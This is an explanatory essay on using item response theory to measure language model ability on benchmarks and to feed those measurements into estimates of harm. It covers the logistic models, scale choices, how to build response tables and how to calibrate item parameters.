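# Item response theory for measuring language model ability and estimating harm

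## What item response theory measures and why a harm estimate might use it

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. An IRT model uses the record of who answered which question correctly to estimate how able each test-taker is, how hard each question is and, in most versions, how well each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Psychometricians, who apply statistics to mental testing, developed IRT in the mid-twentieth century, and large examinations such as the SAT and the Graduate Record Examinations rely on it. Since about 2015, researchers have also applied it to machine learning, treating AI systems as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the test questions.

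An estimate of how much harm a language model could help someone do requires a measurement of the model. The measurement usually available is percent correct, the share of benchmark questions that the model gets right. Item response theory (IRT) provides another measurement. The difference between the two is easiest to see in a small table.

### A small response table

Suppose five language models, A to E, each attempt the same five items, where an item is one scored question or task. A response table records the results, with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 for each correct answer.

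| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Percent correct uses only the row totals, so B and C tie at 60, although B solved item 3 and C solved item 5. The columns suggest that this difference is meaningful. A and B solved item 3, and no model that failed it has a higher total than B. Item 5 is odd because only C, a middling model, solved it, while A, the strongest, failed. C may have been lucky or may know something the others don't, or the answer key may be wrong. Every model solved item 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

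An IRT model uses the whole table to estimate an ability for each language model, written θ (theta), and a difficulty for each item, written b, on the same scale. Most versions also estimate a discrimination for each item, written a, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. The analyst estimates these quantities together, because a model's ability depends on which items it solved and an item's difficulty depends on which models solved it. The table is only an illustration, since five models and five items are far too few for this.

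### The logistic models

Each of the standard formulas gives the probability P that one language model, with ability θ, gets one item right. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or Rasch model, uses difficulty alone:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty the exponent is zero and P is one half, so b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance on the item. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination:

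P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c, the guessing parameter, for items that a test-taker with no ability at all might still get right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c above zero, b marks the ability at which P lies halfway between c and 1, and no longer the 50% point.

If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 under the 2PL, then for a model with θ = −1, a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25. The model's chance of answering correctly is P = 1 / (1 + exp(2.25)), or about 0.10. The chance rises to 0.50 at θ = 0.5 and to about 0.90 at θ = 2.

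| Item | θ = −1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The flatter item in the second row is much less useful for telling which of two models is more able, because a weak model is fairly likely to answer it correctly and a strong model is far from certain to.

For a human examinee, P is somewhat hypothetical, because nobody can answer the same question afresh a hundred times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, points out that a language model can be tested this way. If the model keeps no memory between attempts and chooses its words with some randomness, an evaluator can give it the same item repeatedly and estimate P from the share of correct answers.

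The guessing parameter, c, may not measure guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice item, c should be near 0.25. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) fitted the 3PL to the answers of machine learning classifiers on a problem with three possible classes. Four of the items they show had c values of roughly 0, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.71, although a classifier guessing at random would have been right about 36% of the time. They concluded that c was acting as an extra degree of freedom in the curve fitting, unrelated to chance.

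Discrimination changes how answers add up to an ability. Under the Rasch model, the probability of a language model's entire row of answers, S of them correct, is

exp(θS − sum of b over the items it got right) / product over all items of (1 + exp(θ − b))

Ability and the answers appear together only in the product θS. Once S is known, which items were answered correctly gives no further information about θ, so S is called a sufficient statistic. Under the Rasch model, B and C in the small table therefore have the same estimated ability, and percent correct loses no information about ability.

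Under the 2PL, the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly replaces S. If item 3 has a = 2.0 and item 5 has a = 0.4, B's weighted total exceeds C's by 1.6, and B gets the higher ability estimate. Difficulty does not enter the weights, so when two models have attempted the same items, a correct answer to a hard item counts for more than one to an easy item only if the hard item also discriminates better. Under the 3PL it can even count for less, because a lucky guess becomes the likelier explanation when an item is far above a model's level. Accounts of IRT often give the impression that hard questions earn extra credit. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that respondents who tend to solve the most difficult items receive high abilities, which is true as a tendency because able models solve more items of every kind.

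Stanford AIMS Lab argues that an evaluator who treats average scores as measures of ability has implicitly assumed the Rasch model and ought to check whether it fits. If ability and difficulty act only through their difference, and the raw total is a sufficient statistic for ability, then the curve must be logistic and the model must be Rasch's. Percent correct doesn't require the Rasch model when it only describes how a language model did on a given set of items.

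### Three assumptions

Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, a historical review of the field, name three conditions that underlie most modern IRT models.

The first assumption is that a single ability drives the responses (unidimensionality). If a benchmark mixes mathematics and programming, a language model that is strong in mathematics and weak in programming will beat a rival on some items and lose to it on others, and no single θ can reproduce both results. Multidimensional versions of IRT give each model several abilities, but their results are harder to use in a calculation that requires one number.

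The second assumption is local independence, which means that once a language model's ability is known, its success on one item does not help predict its success on another. Items can still be correlated across models, because able models tend to do well on all of them, but θ must account for all of that correlation. Sijtsma and Junker give an example where the assumption fails, in which people learn as they work through a long test. A language model that sees every item in a fresh context cannot learn that way, but benchmark items can be dependent for other reasons, such as sharing a passage or a prompt template. Ten questions on one passage provide less evidence than ten separate questions, so an IRT model that treats them as separate will make the ability estimate look more precise than it is.

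The last requirement, monotonicity, is that success never becomes less likely as ability rises. An item with negative discrimination violates monotonicity because weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones. An obvious possible cause is a wrong answer key.

### The zero and the unit of the scale

The formulas use ability and difficulty only in the term a(θ − b). Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every θ and b by 10 and dividing every a by 10. If we rescale this way and then add 100, the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has a = 0.15 and b = 105, and a model at θ = 2 moves to 120 but still has a 0.90 chance of success.

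Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. They usually set the average ability in some reference population to 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that population spreads, to 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that population's average, so readers need to know which population was used. A system at 1.2 relative to a pool of crowd workers does better than most of those people, which is a different claim from being at 1.2 relative to last year's language models. An ability of 0 does not mean no ability, just as 0 °C does not mean no heat, and a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as a model at θ = 1.

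Researchers dispute whether equal distances on the scale mean equal differences in ability. Under the Rasch model, a gap of one unit between two language models multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every item. Under the 2PL, the same gap multiplies the odds by about 4.5 on an item with a = 1.5 and by about 1.6 on an item with a = 0.5. Followers of Rasch take this to show that only his model derives a true unit from the data, and that items which do not fit it should be dropped. Their opponents reply that dropping such items discards information, and that a scale which fits the data is good enough for ranking and selection. Stanford AIMS Lab accepts both points and describes the 2PL's unit as a stipulation. The dispute hardly matters for ranking language models, but it matters more for estimating how much riskier a model becomes with each unit of ability it gains, because that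 estimate depends on the unit.

### From examinations to language models

Item response theory (IRT) builds mainly on a 1927 model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone of how people compare two stimuli. In that model, each stimulus has a position on a scale, and random error decides the comparison when the positions are close. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, replaced one stimulus with a test-taker and the other with an item. His 1952 model used the cumulative normal curve, which is almost indistinguishable from the logistic curve after rescaling. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Allan Birnbaum began developing the theory of logistic models with more parameters in 1957 and published it in full in 1968, as chapters of Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*. Computers were at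 first not powerful enough for routine use of IRT, and large testing programmes adopted it mainly from the 1980s.

In 2016, after a smaller trial of their own with one type of classifier, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied item response theory to 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods, treating each data point as an item. One of their datasets was artificial, with 200 points, and they had deliberately corrupted 10% of it with noise. Using only right and wrong answers, the method assigned negative discrimination to exactly the 20 corrupted items. The researchers had also added an imaginary classifier that is always right, but many real classifiers received higher abilities than it did. A correct answer on an item with negative discrimination counts as evidence of lower ability, so the perfect classifier lost credit on every corrupted item. Once the researchers removed those items,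 it ranked first.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) introduced item response theory to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, as far as they knew for the first time. Their task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They chose 90 easier sentence pairs, on which all five earlier annotators had agreed, and 90 harder pairs, on which four of the five had. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers labelled each set. A single ability did not fit the responses, and the analysis pointed to a separate ability for each of the three possible answers. The researchers dropped items that fitted badly and used the remaining 124 of the 180 to score a neural network against the human population.

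| Type of sentence pair | Accuracy | Ability (θ) | Percentile among crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, easier set | 96.5% | −0.133 | 45 |
| Contradiction, easier set | 87.9% | 1.539 | 94 |
| Contradiction, harder set | 78.9% | 1.777 | 96 |

The network's ability estimate was lowest on the entailment pairs, where its accuracy was highest, because nearly everybody found those pairs easy. On contradictions, its accuracy was nine points lower on the harder set than on the easier one, but its ability estimate hardly changed, as one would hope from a measure that accounts for difficulty. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Lalor and colleagues computed accuracy over a larger pool of items than they used to estimate ability. The ability estimates also compare the network with people, not with other AI systems.

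Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, studied only AI systems, using 161 from the public leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark with 11,873 items in its development set. One of their models capped the chance of success below 1 to allow for items so flawed that even the best system may fail them. To test reliability, they drew two non-overlapping samples of items, ranked the systems on each and measured how well the rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy at every sample size, especially in small samples. The researchers rightly call the gain modest, since the two methods rank systems in much the same order on a benchmark with thousands of items and a full response table.

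Ranking, though, is a forgiving use. It requires only that the order be right. A risk estimate also needs the distances.

### A benchmark result as an input to a harm estimate

A risk model breaks a possible harm into numbers that people can estimate separately. For example, a simple risk model for malware calculates the expected loss in a year by multiplying the number of criminal groups that try to build a new strain, the chance that a group succeeds, and the average loss per success. A language model that writes and debugs code might raise the chance of success. A harm parameter is a number in a risk model that AI ability may change. Here it is p, the chance that a group succeeds in building the malware with the language model's help.

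The analyst cannot observe p for a model that came out last week, but can estimate it from something measurable, called the conditioning variable. This could be the model's percent correct on a cybersecurity benchmark, its ability θ on the same benchmark, or the hardest task it reliably solves. The link function is the curve that gives a value of p for each value of the conditioning variable. One way to obtain the curve is to ask experts for p at a few values of that variable and interpolate between their answers.

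An invented example shows why the choice of conditioning variable matters. Suppose every item on the benchmark has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, as in the worked curve above. Experts who have studied two language models estimate p at 0.10 for the first, which has θ = 0 and scores 32%, and at 0.15 for the second, which has θ = 1 and scores 68%. A third model has θ = 3 and scores 98%. An analyst who extends a straight line through the two known points gets p = 0.19 for the third model if the horizontal axis is percent correct, and p = 0.25 if it is ability. If 20 groups a year make the attempt and each success costs $5 million, the expected annual loss is $19 million using percent correct and $25 million using ability.

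The benchmark data can't show which figure is nearer the truth. On this set of identical items, ability and percent correct rise together and each determines the other, so an analyst can redraw any curve from one axis to the other without losing information. The figures differ because each assumes a straight line on a different axis, and a straight line on one axis becomes a curve on the other. An analyst who uses θ must still justify the shape of the link function.

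The two inputs differ more seriously when the items change. Suppose that a model scores 98% and the benchmark's owners replace the old items with harder ones that have b = 3. The third model now scores 50%. The old link function converts that score to p = 0.125, which wrongly implies that the model has become less dangerous. Its ability is still 3, provided that the analyst has placed the old and new items on one scale. A link function drawn for one scale gives wrong answers on a scale with a different zero or unit, so anyone who recalibrates the items has to adjust the function to match.

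IRT cannot detect differences in skill that do not affect how contestants answer the items. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a test with a third of its items at difficulties from 0 to 1, a third from 2 to 3 and a third from 6 to 7, and a leading contestant with a skill of 4. They argue that no challenger will reliably beat the leader without a skill above 6. How far this holds depends on the items' discrimination, a. With every item at the middle of its band and a = 1, the leader would average 62% and a challenger with a skill of 5 would average 70%, a difference that a long test could easily detect. With a = 3, the averages are 66% and 67%, and an ability estimate computed from the same answers can separate the two contestants little better than the scores do. The estimate can, however, include a wide margin of error over that part of the scale, which an analyst can carry into the estimate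 of p.

A good fit also doesn't prove that θ measures the right thing. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark of coding problems scraped from the web. Its results might form a perfectly regular scale of how much each language model has memorised. A link function built on that scale would estimate the criminal group's chance of success from the model's recall of published solutions, even though the group needs to write something new.

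## Preparing the table of models and test items

Whoever builds a response table decides what each row represents, what counts as a success, and how to handle cells with no usable result. The ability estimate depends on all of these decisions, and a statistical model can correct for only some of the bad ones.

### What counts as one test-taker

A language model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, cannot answer a question by themselves. Someone has to supply a prompt, a rule for choosing words, a limit on the output and perhaps tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A change to any of these can change the answers. The safest definition of a test-taker is therefore everything that stays the same while the items vary: the weights together with the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and token budget. (A token is the fragment of text that a model produces at each step.)

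One set of weights can fill several rows of the table. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 80 open-source models on the same mathematics problems under two prompts, one with a worked example and one without, and counted each combination of model and prompt separately. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 models at four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words, for a total of 84 configurations.

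For a harm estimate, each row should represent a model set up as an attacker could set it up. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) allowed chat models one attempt per item and at most 1,024 tokens of output, which is usually enough to show whether a model refuses a request. With the same cap on a hacking benchmark, the ability estimate would describe a system that no serious criminal group would use, since the group could let the model work for hours with a terminal. An analyst who can't afford the stronger set-up should at least state the weaker one in the row's label. The label also needs a date, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

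### Models that are related

The usual standard errors for item parameters assume that the test-takers are independent. This is doubtful for large public tables because many of their entries are fine-tuned models, made by training published weights a little further and uploading the result under a new name. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards and warn that these do not all come from independently developed families.

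Related models distort the calibration when they share more than similar ability. Similar ability alone is harmless because θ accounts for it. If a base model memorised item 12, its 200 descendants will probably all pass it, and the calibration will treat their passes as 200 independent results. A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough effective number of models, n / (1 + (m − 1)r), for n models in families of m, where r is the correlation between relatives' answers to an item after allowing for ability. A hundred models in ten equal families with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 18 independent ones.

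Takayama and Shimizu found signs that models from the same family produce similar results. They plotted each model's ability against the average probability it gave to the right answer on questions about government and politics, and the points fell into several curved bands. Most of the models in one band were derived from Mistral, an open-weight model. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each item by its discrimination, but they point out that the equation for estimating ability guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the family differences had disappeared.

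Xu and colleagues suggest giving each model family its own distribution of abilities. That would account for similar abilities within a family, but not for related models having memorized the same test item. A simpler precaution is to keep related models on the same side of the split when testing a calibration on new models. Balkır and colleagues held out four models at a time and removed all their temperature variants from the calibration data, which left 68 configurations of the other 17 models.

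### One attempt or several

The simplest response to record is a single attempt, marked 1 or 0. This is noisy because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, which is why Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) call language models "fickle-minded" in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*. If the true chance of success is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single attempt and 0.14 for the share correct in ten attempts. Repeated attempts make a cell more precise, but as Takayama and Shimizu stress, they add neither models nor items, so they can't replace either.

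The evaluator should store the result of each attempt, not just the majority verdict. A model that succeeds one time in five fails by majority vote, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and can tell when one has worked will succeed with a probability of 0.89.

### Rewording the question

Changing the words of a question while keeping its meaning can also change the answer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a revision of their 2025 paper *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat this as a systematic effect of the wording. In their version of the 2PL, the chance of success is the usual logistic curve plus a shift s(x) that depends on the wording x. They assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of putting a question. (Because the shift sits outside the curve, the sum can exceed 1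 or fall below 0, so the formula is a convenient approximation at best.)

A benchmark normally contains one wording of each question, which its writers did not choose at random. If their phrasing tends to suit a model, the model's score will be too high however many questions they write. Jo and Wilson therefore propose scoring the model on several rewordings of each question and averaging the results within each question. To get a margin of error, they repeatedly resample the questions with replacement and recompute the overall average. They resample whole questions, keeping the rewordings of each one together, because twenty rewordings of one question provide less information than twenty different questions.

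In their experiments, accuracy on a single question typically varied between rewordings by 10 to 50 percentage points for smaller open-source models, and by 0 to 30 points for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. For the two OpenAI models, average accuracy over a whole benchmark varied by at most 8 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may vary less.

In the response table, rewordings of an item belong under that item, with a label for each version, because entering them as separate items would violate local independence. The average score across versions is the natural entry for estimating ability. For estimating harm, the most successful version may matter more than the average, because a persistent attacker will keep whichever wording works.

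### Combining probabilities with right-or-wrong records

On multiple-choice items, some evaluation systems record the probability that a model assigns to each option. The probability of the correct option gives more information than a score of 1 or 0. It is often unavailable, because some companies do not release it and because a model that reasons at length before answering does not have one before it starts reasoning.

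Takayama and Shimizu fit both kinds of record together. Let q be the response, either a probability or a plain 1 or 0, and let P be the chance of success under the 2PL. Their method chooses the abilities and item parameters that maximise the sum over all cells of

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

For a right answer this is log P, as in ordinary IRT. A probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one. The method requires only that binary responses and probabilities have the same expected value, and assumes nothing about how the probabilities are distributed around it. The formula also follows an old convention of multiplying a(θ − b) by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in the paper's results is 1.7 in a 2PL model without this factor.

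For the same expected value, a probability varies no more than a right-or-wrong answer and may vary far less. In simulations that started with 100 models with only binary records, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with binary records. When the sample started with 100 models with probabilities, adding models with binary records at first made the estimates worse, because the method weights both kinds of record equally.

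The size of the gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are assumed to be. For an item with P = 0.5, the simulated probabilities had about a twentieth of the variance of a binary answer. Takayama and Shimizu drew on studies of how much a model's stated probability changes when someone repeats the query. But a model may consistently put 0.97 on the correct answer to a question where its ability predicts 0.6, because it knows that particular fact. Repeating the query would reveal no noise, yet the response would still be a poor guide to θ. Real gains are therefore probably smaller than the simulated ones.

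The assumption of equal expected values can also fail. Twenty-two models appeared on both the leaderboard that recorded probabilities and the one that recorded right or wrong answers, and the binary records tended to give higher ability estimates. A model that puts 0.6 on the correct option of every item averages 0.6 by probability but scores 100% if its most probable option is always taken as its answer. Converting the probabilities into answers this way closed most of the gap in average accuracy, though differences remained for particular models and subjects. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of ability was 0.13 from probabilities, 0.50 from binary answers and 0.18 from the two combined, so adding the binary answers made the estimates for these models less precise.

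### Graded scores

Many tasks have no single right answer. An evaluator scores a summary or a translation on a scale, either with a formula that compares it with a reference text or by asking another language model to judge it. Balkır and colleagues handle such scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a normal distribution whose mean is the familiar logistic curve:

mean = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), variance = k × mean × (1 − mean)

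The variance equals that of a right-or-wrong answer when k = 1 and is smaller when k is below 1, which makes a graded score more precise. The researchers estimate one k for each combination of dataset and scoring method by dividing the squared errors in the calibration data by those that right-or-wrong answers would have produced. Because k serves as 1/a², all items in a set share one discrimination. The researchers calculate an item's difficulty directly from its average score. For example, an average of 0.3 gives b = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

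Some scoring formulas use little of their range. Most models might score between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, so the researchers stretch the averages to fill the interval from 0 to 1 before computing difficulty. This is harmless for ranking models, which was their aim. A risk analyst should be more careful, because after stretching, an expected score of 0.5 marks only the middle of the range these models and items produced, not a fixed level of quality.

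### Response length as evidence

Psychometricians have long used the time a person takes on an item as extra evidence of ability. Jo and Wilson argue that the delay before a language model answers usually reflects hardware, network traffic and server load more than ability. The number of reasoning tokens is a better analogue of human response time, since a reasoning model partly determines how long it works.

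Xu and colleagues build this into a model called LaRT, in which correctness depends on ability θ in much the usual way. The logarithm of the response length depends on a second trait, speed (τ), and on how much reasoning the item tends to require. Length affects the ability estimate only through ρ, the correlation between the two traits across models. In their data, ρ was strongly negative on all four mathematics benchmarks, meaning that models with higher ability tended to write longer responses.

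Their formula for precision, which is one divided by the variance of the ability estimate, shows how much length can contribute. Before any items are counted, the precision is 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is 1 when length and ability are unrelated and 2.8 when ρ = −0.8, the value in their simulations. An item with the average discrimination in those simulations adds at most 0.36, so the length data add about as much precision as five well-chosen items. This helps noticeably on a competition paper with 30 problems but hardly at all on a benchmark with 500.

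LaRT can also rank a model higher for writing more. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 solved 15 problems using 5,168 tokens on average, and another solved 14 using 5,922. Ordinary IRT placed the first version higher, while LaRT placed the second higher because it wrote more. This may be statistically sound for a population in which length goes with ability, but it is a problem in a harm estimate, because a developer could raise a model's estimated ability by training it to write more without solving any more problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and get the answer wrong. For risk work, it seems wiser to define each test-taker as a model with a fixed token budget and to report length separately.

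### Items and cells to remove or mark

If every model passes an item, or every model fails it, the item's difficulty estimate goes to minus or plus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks to 5,067 by dropping such items and unanswered ones. The same problem arises for models that pass or fail every item. Xu and colleagues deleted every model that solved nothing, which keeps the fit stable but removes the weakest models from the population that defines the scale.

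If the table will be reused for later models, it is better to mark items for exclusion than to delete them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, drop items that more than 95% of models pass, items with almost no variation, and items whose correlation with the total score is below 0.1. Suppose only the best of 3,000 models solves an item, and that model's total score is three standard deviations above average. The item's correlation with the total is then about 0.05, so the last rule would drop it. But next year's models may begin to solve such items, and a risk analyst will want them in the table. A low correlation can also come from a wrong answer key, which is a reason to inspect an item before discarding it.

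A score can also be missing because the judge failed, even though the model responded. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks, but only 134 also had a valid score for every remaining item. Analyses that need complete rows therefore excluded another 35 models because of failed judgements. An IRT fit can use incomplete rows, so the analyst can leave those cells blank, provided that the judge does not fail more often on one kind of answer.

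Refusals need their own code in the table. A refusal scores 1 on most of the safety benchmarks in that study, but it would normally score 0 on a hacking benchmark. The ability estimate would then mix skill with willingness, even though an attacker who gets round the refusal can still use the skill. Leaving refusals blank can also bias the estimate, since a model may refuse mainly the most dangerous tasks. The best remedy is to test a version of the model without the refusal training. If that isn't possible, the analyst can fit the table once with refusals as 0s and once with them as blanks, and report both ability estimates.

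### Results that are missing for a reason

A cell that nobody ran should be blank, never 0. Whether the blank does any harm depends on why it is there.

A model with θ = 0 that faces ten items with b = 0 and ten with b = 2, all with a = 1, should pass about 31% of them. If the evaluator skips the hard ten to save money, percent correct rises to 50, but the ability estimate stays near 0 because the fit accounts for which items the model attempted. Cells missing purely by chance cause even less trouble because they only make the estimate less precise.

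Suppose a developer runs the ten easier items, passes five, and publishes the five successes with only two of the failures. The published record is 5 out of 7, and the ability estimate is log(5/2), or 0.92. IRT does not correct for this omission, because whether a result is missing depends on whether it was a success or a failure. An outside evaluator can run the missing items. If that is impossible, refitting with every suspicious blank scored as a failure shows how far the estimate could fall.

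*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations of sparse tables, with 8 to 12 systems, 4 to 8 items and biased gaps, in which IRT recovers the true abilities and simple averages do not. The simulated answers came from the 2PL itself, which favours IRT, and the paper leaves tests on real data to future work. The result does not justify ignoring unpublished failures.

### How large the tables are

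Published calibrations vary greatly in size, and the number of rows often depends as much on what counts as a test-taker as on the number of models. Takayama and Shimizu report more than 5,000 model records for metabench, a shortened set of six benchmarks by Kipnis and colleagues (2025).

| Study | Test-takers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Balkır and colleagues | 84 configurations of 21 models | Five text-generation benchmarks |
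| Xu and colleagues | 138, from over 80 models under two prompts | 600 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 161 leaderboard systems | 11,873 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 models | 5,067 after removals |
| Li and colleagues | Over 3,000 models | Five benchmarks; 5,600 items in one of them |
| Kipnis and colleagues | Over 5,000 model records | Six benchmarks |
| Takayama and Shimizu | 6,544 model entries | 14,042 in 57 subjects |

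In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, and the error in ability shrank with the square root of the number of items. With thousands of multiple-choice questions, we can therefore estimate a model's ability precisely if enough different models have answered them to calibrate the questions.

Benchmarks closer to a real attack are much smaller. Cybench has 40 tasks, taken from hacking competitions, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. Even if these tasks were as informative as the items of a 1,000-question test, the standard error of ability would be five times as large. Each task can also take an AI agent a long time, which limits how many models an evaluator can test. Repeated attempts and partial credit provide more information per task, but if every recent model solves 15 tasks and none solves another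 5, only the remaining 20 distinguish those models.

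## Estimating item difficulty and discrimination

Calibration estimates each item's difficulty b and, in the 2PL, its discrimination a from a table of responses. The language models' abilities are also unknown, so the analyst has to infer them from the same table. All calibration methods start from the likelihood and differ mainly in how they treat these abilities.

### The likelihood of a response table

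The likelihood is the probability of the observed table under a given set of abilities and item parameters. Let x be 1 if a language model passed an item and 0 if it failed, and let P be its chance of success under the 2PL. A cell has probability P if x = 1 and 1 − P if x = 0. Under local independence, the probability of the whole table is

L = product over all filled cells of P^x × (1 − P)^(1 − x)

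The calculation leaves out blank cells. Software adds the probabilities' logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a product of thousands of them is too small for a computer to store.

Suppose three models with abilities −1, 0.5 and 2 attempt one item, and only the weakest fails. If the item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the likelihood of these answers is 0.905 × 0.5 × 0.905, or 0.41. With the same a and b = −0.25, the likelihood is 0.755 × 0.755 × 0.967, or 0.55, so the lower difficulty fits the answers better. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values that maximize L, the likelihood of all the answers in the table.

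Some software writes the exponent as aθ + d instead of a(θ − b). The intercept d measures how easy the item is for a model with θ = 0, and b equals −d/a. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses this form and reports −d, rather than b, as the item's difficulty. If two items both have d = −1, but a is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, then b is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Anyone reusing published item parameters should therefore check which form they are in.

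### Fixing the zero, the unit and the direction

The likelihood has no unique maximum until the analyst fixes the scale, because shifting the scale's zero or changing its unit leaves every probability the same. Reversing the sign of every θ, a and b also leaves the probabilities the same, but would give the weakest model the highest ability.

Assuming that abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 fixes the zero and unit of the ability scale. Qu and colleagues fix its direction by requiring every discrimination a to be zero or positive. However, this constraint hides negative discrimination, which is a useful sign of a wrong answer key. An item that would have had a negative a gets a = 0 instead and looks merely uninformative. An analyst who wants to find wrong keys should first fit the model without the constraint and, if necessary, flip the whole scale so that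 ability rises with the total score.

Qu and colleagues also offer a proof that, once the discriminations are non-negative, the data determine the rank order of the abilities, the discriminations and the intercepts. For the intercepts, this holds only once the zero of the ability scale is fixed. Suppose one item has a = 0.5 and d = 0, and another has a = 1.5 and d = 0.5. Raising every ability by 1 and lowering each d by the item's a changes no probability, but the intercepts become −0.5 and −1, so the second item changes from the easier to the harder. Their published algorithm does not fix the zero, so users should centre the abilities themselves before comparing items.

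Fitting response tables separately puts their item parameters on separate scales. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits 53 tables independently. Eleven are for a mathematics benchmark, one per language, and 42 are for a general-knowledge benchmark, one for each combination of seven languages and six subject areas. A question with b = 0.5 in one language's table and 0.9 in another's isn't necessarily harder in the second language, because the zero point and unit of the two scales may differ.

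### Marginal maximum likelihood

The most direct approach, joint maximum likelihood, treats each language model's ability as another unknown and maximises L over all the abilities and item parameters together. Its estimates are biased on short tests. Under the Rasch model with J items, it exaggerates the spread of the difficulties by a factor of roughly J/(J − 1), an error of about 2.6% with 40 items and a negligible one with 500. Adding more language models does not help, because each one adds another unknown ability.

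Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this bias by averaging over ability. For each model, the analyst calculates the probability of its row of answers at every possible ability, weights each result by how common that ability is assumed to be, and adds them up:

L for one model = ∫ [product over its items of P^x × (1 − P)^(1 − x)] g(θ) dθ

Here g(θ) is the assumed distribution of abilities, usually the standard normal. The formula no longer depends on individual abilities, so only the item parameters remain to be estimated.

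The standard algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), replaces the integral with a grid of ability values and alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each model belongs at each grid point. For example, the grid might have three points, −1, 0 and 1, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If a model passes two items with a = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 1, the chance of passing both is 0.03, 0.13 or 0.37 at the three points. Multiplying these chances by the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 that the model belongs at each point. EM treats these probabilities as fractions of a model. The second step fits each item's curve to the resulting fractional counts of passes and failures. The new curves change the fractions, so EM repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

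Standard errors for the item parameters can be calculated from how sharply the likelihood peaks. They can also be estimated with the bootstrap, which draws models from the table with replacement, refits the parameters, and measures how much they vary across hundreds of repetitions. Drawing whole families of related models instead of individual models gives more realistic standard errors.

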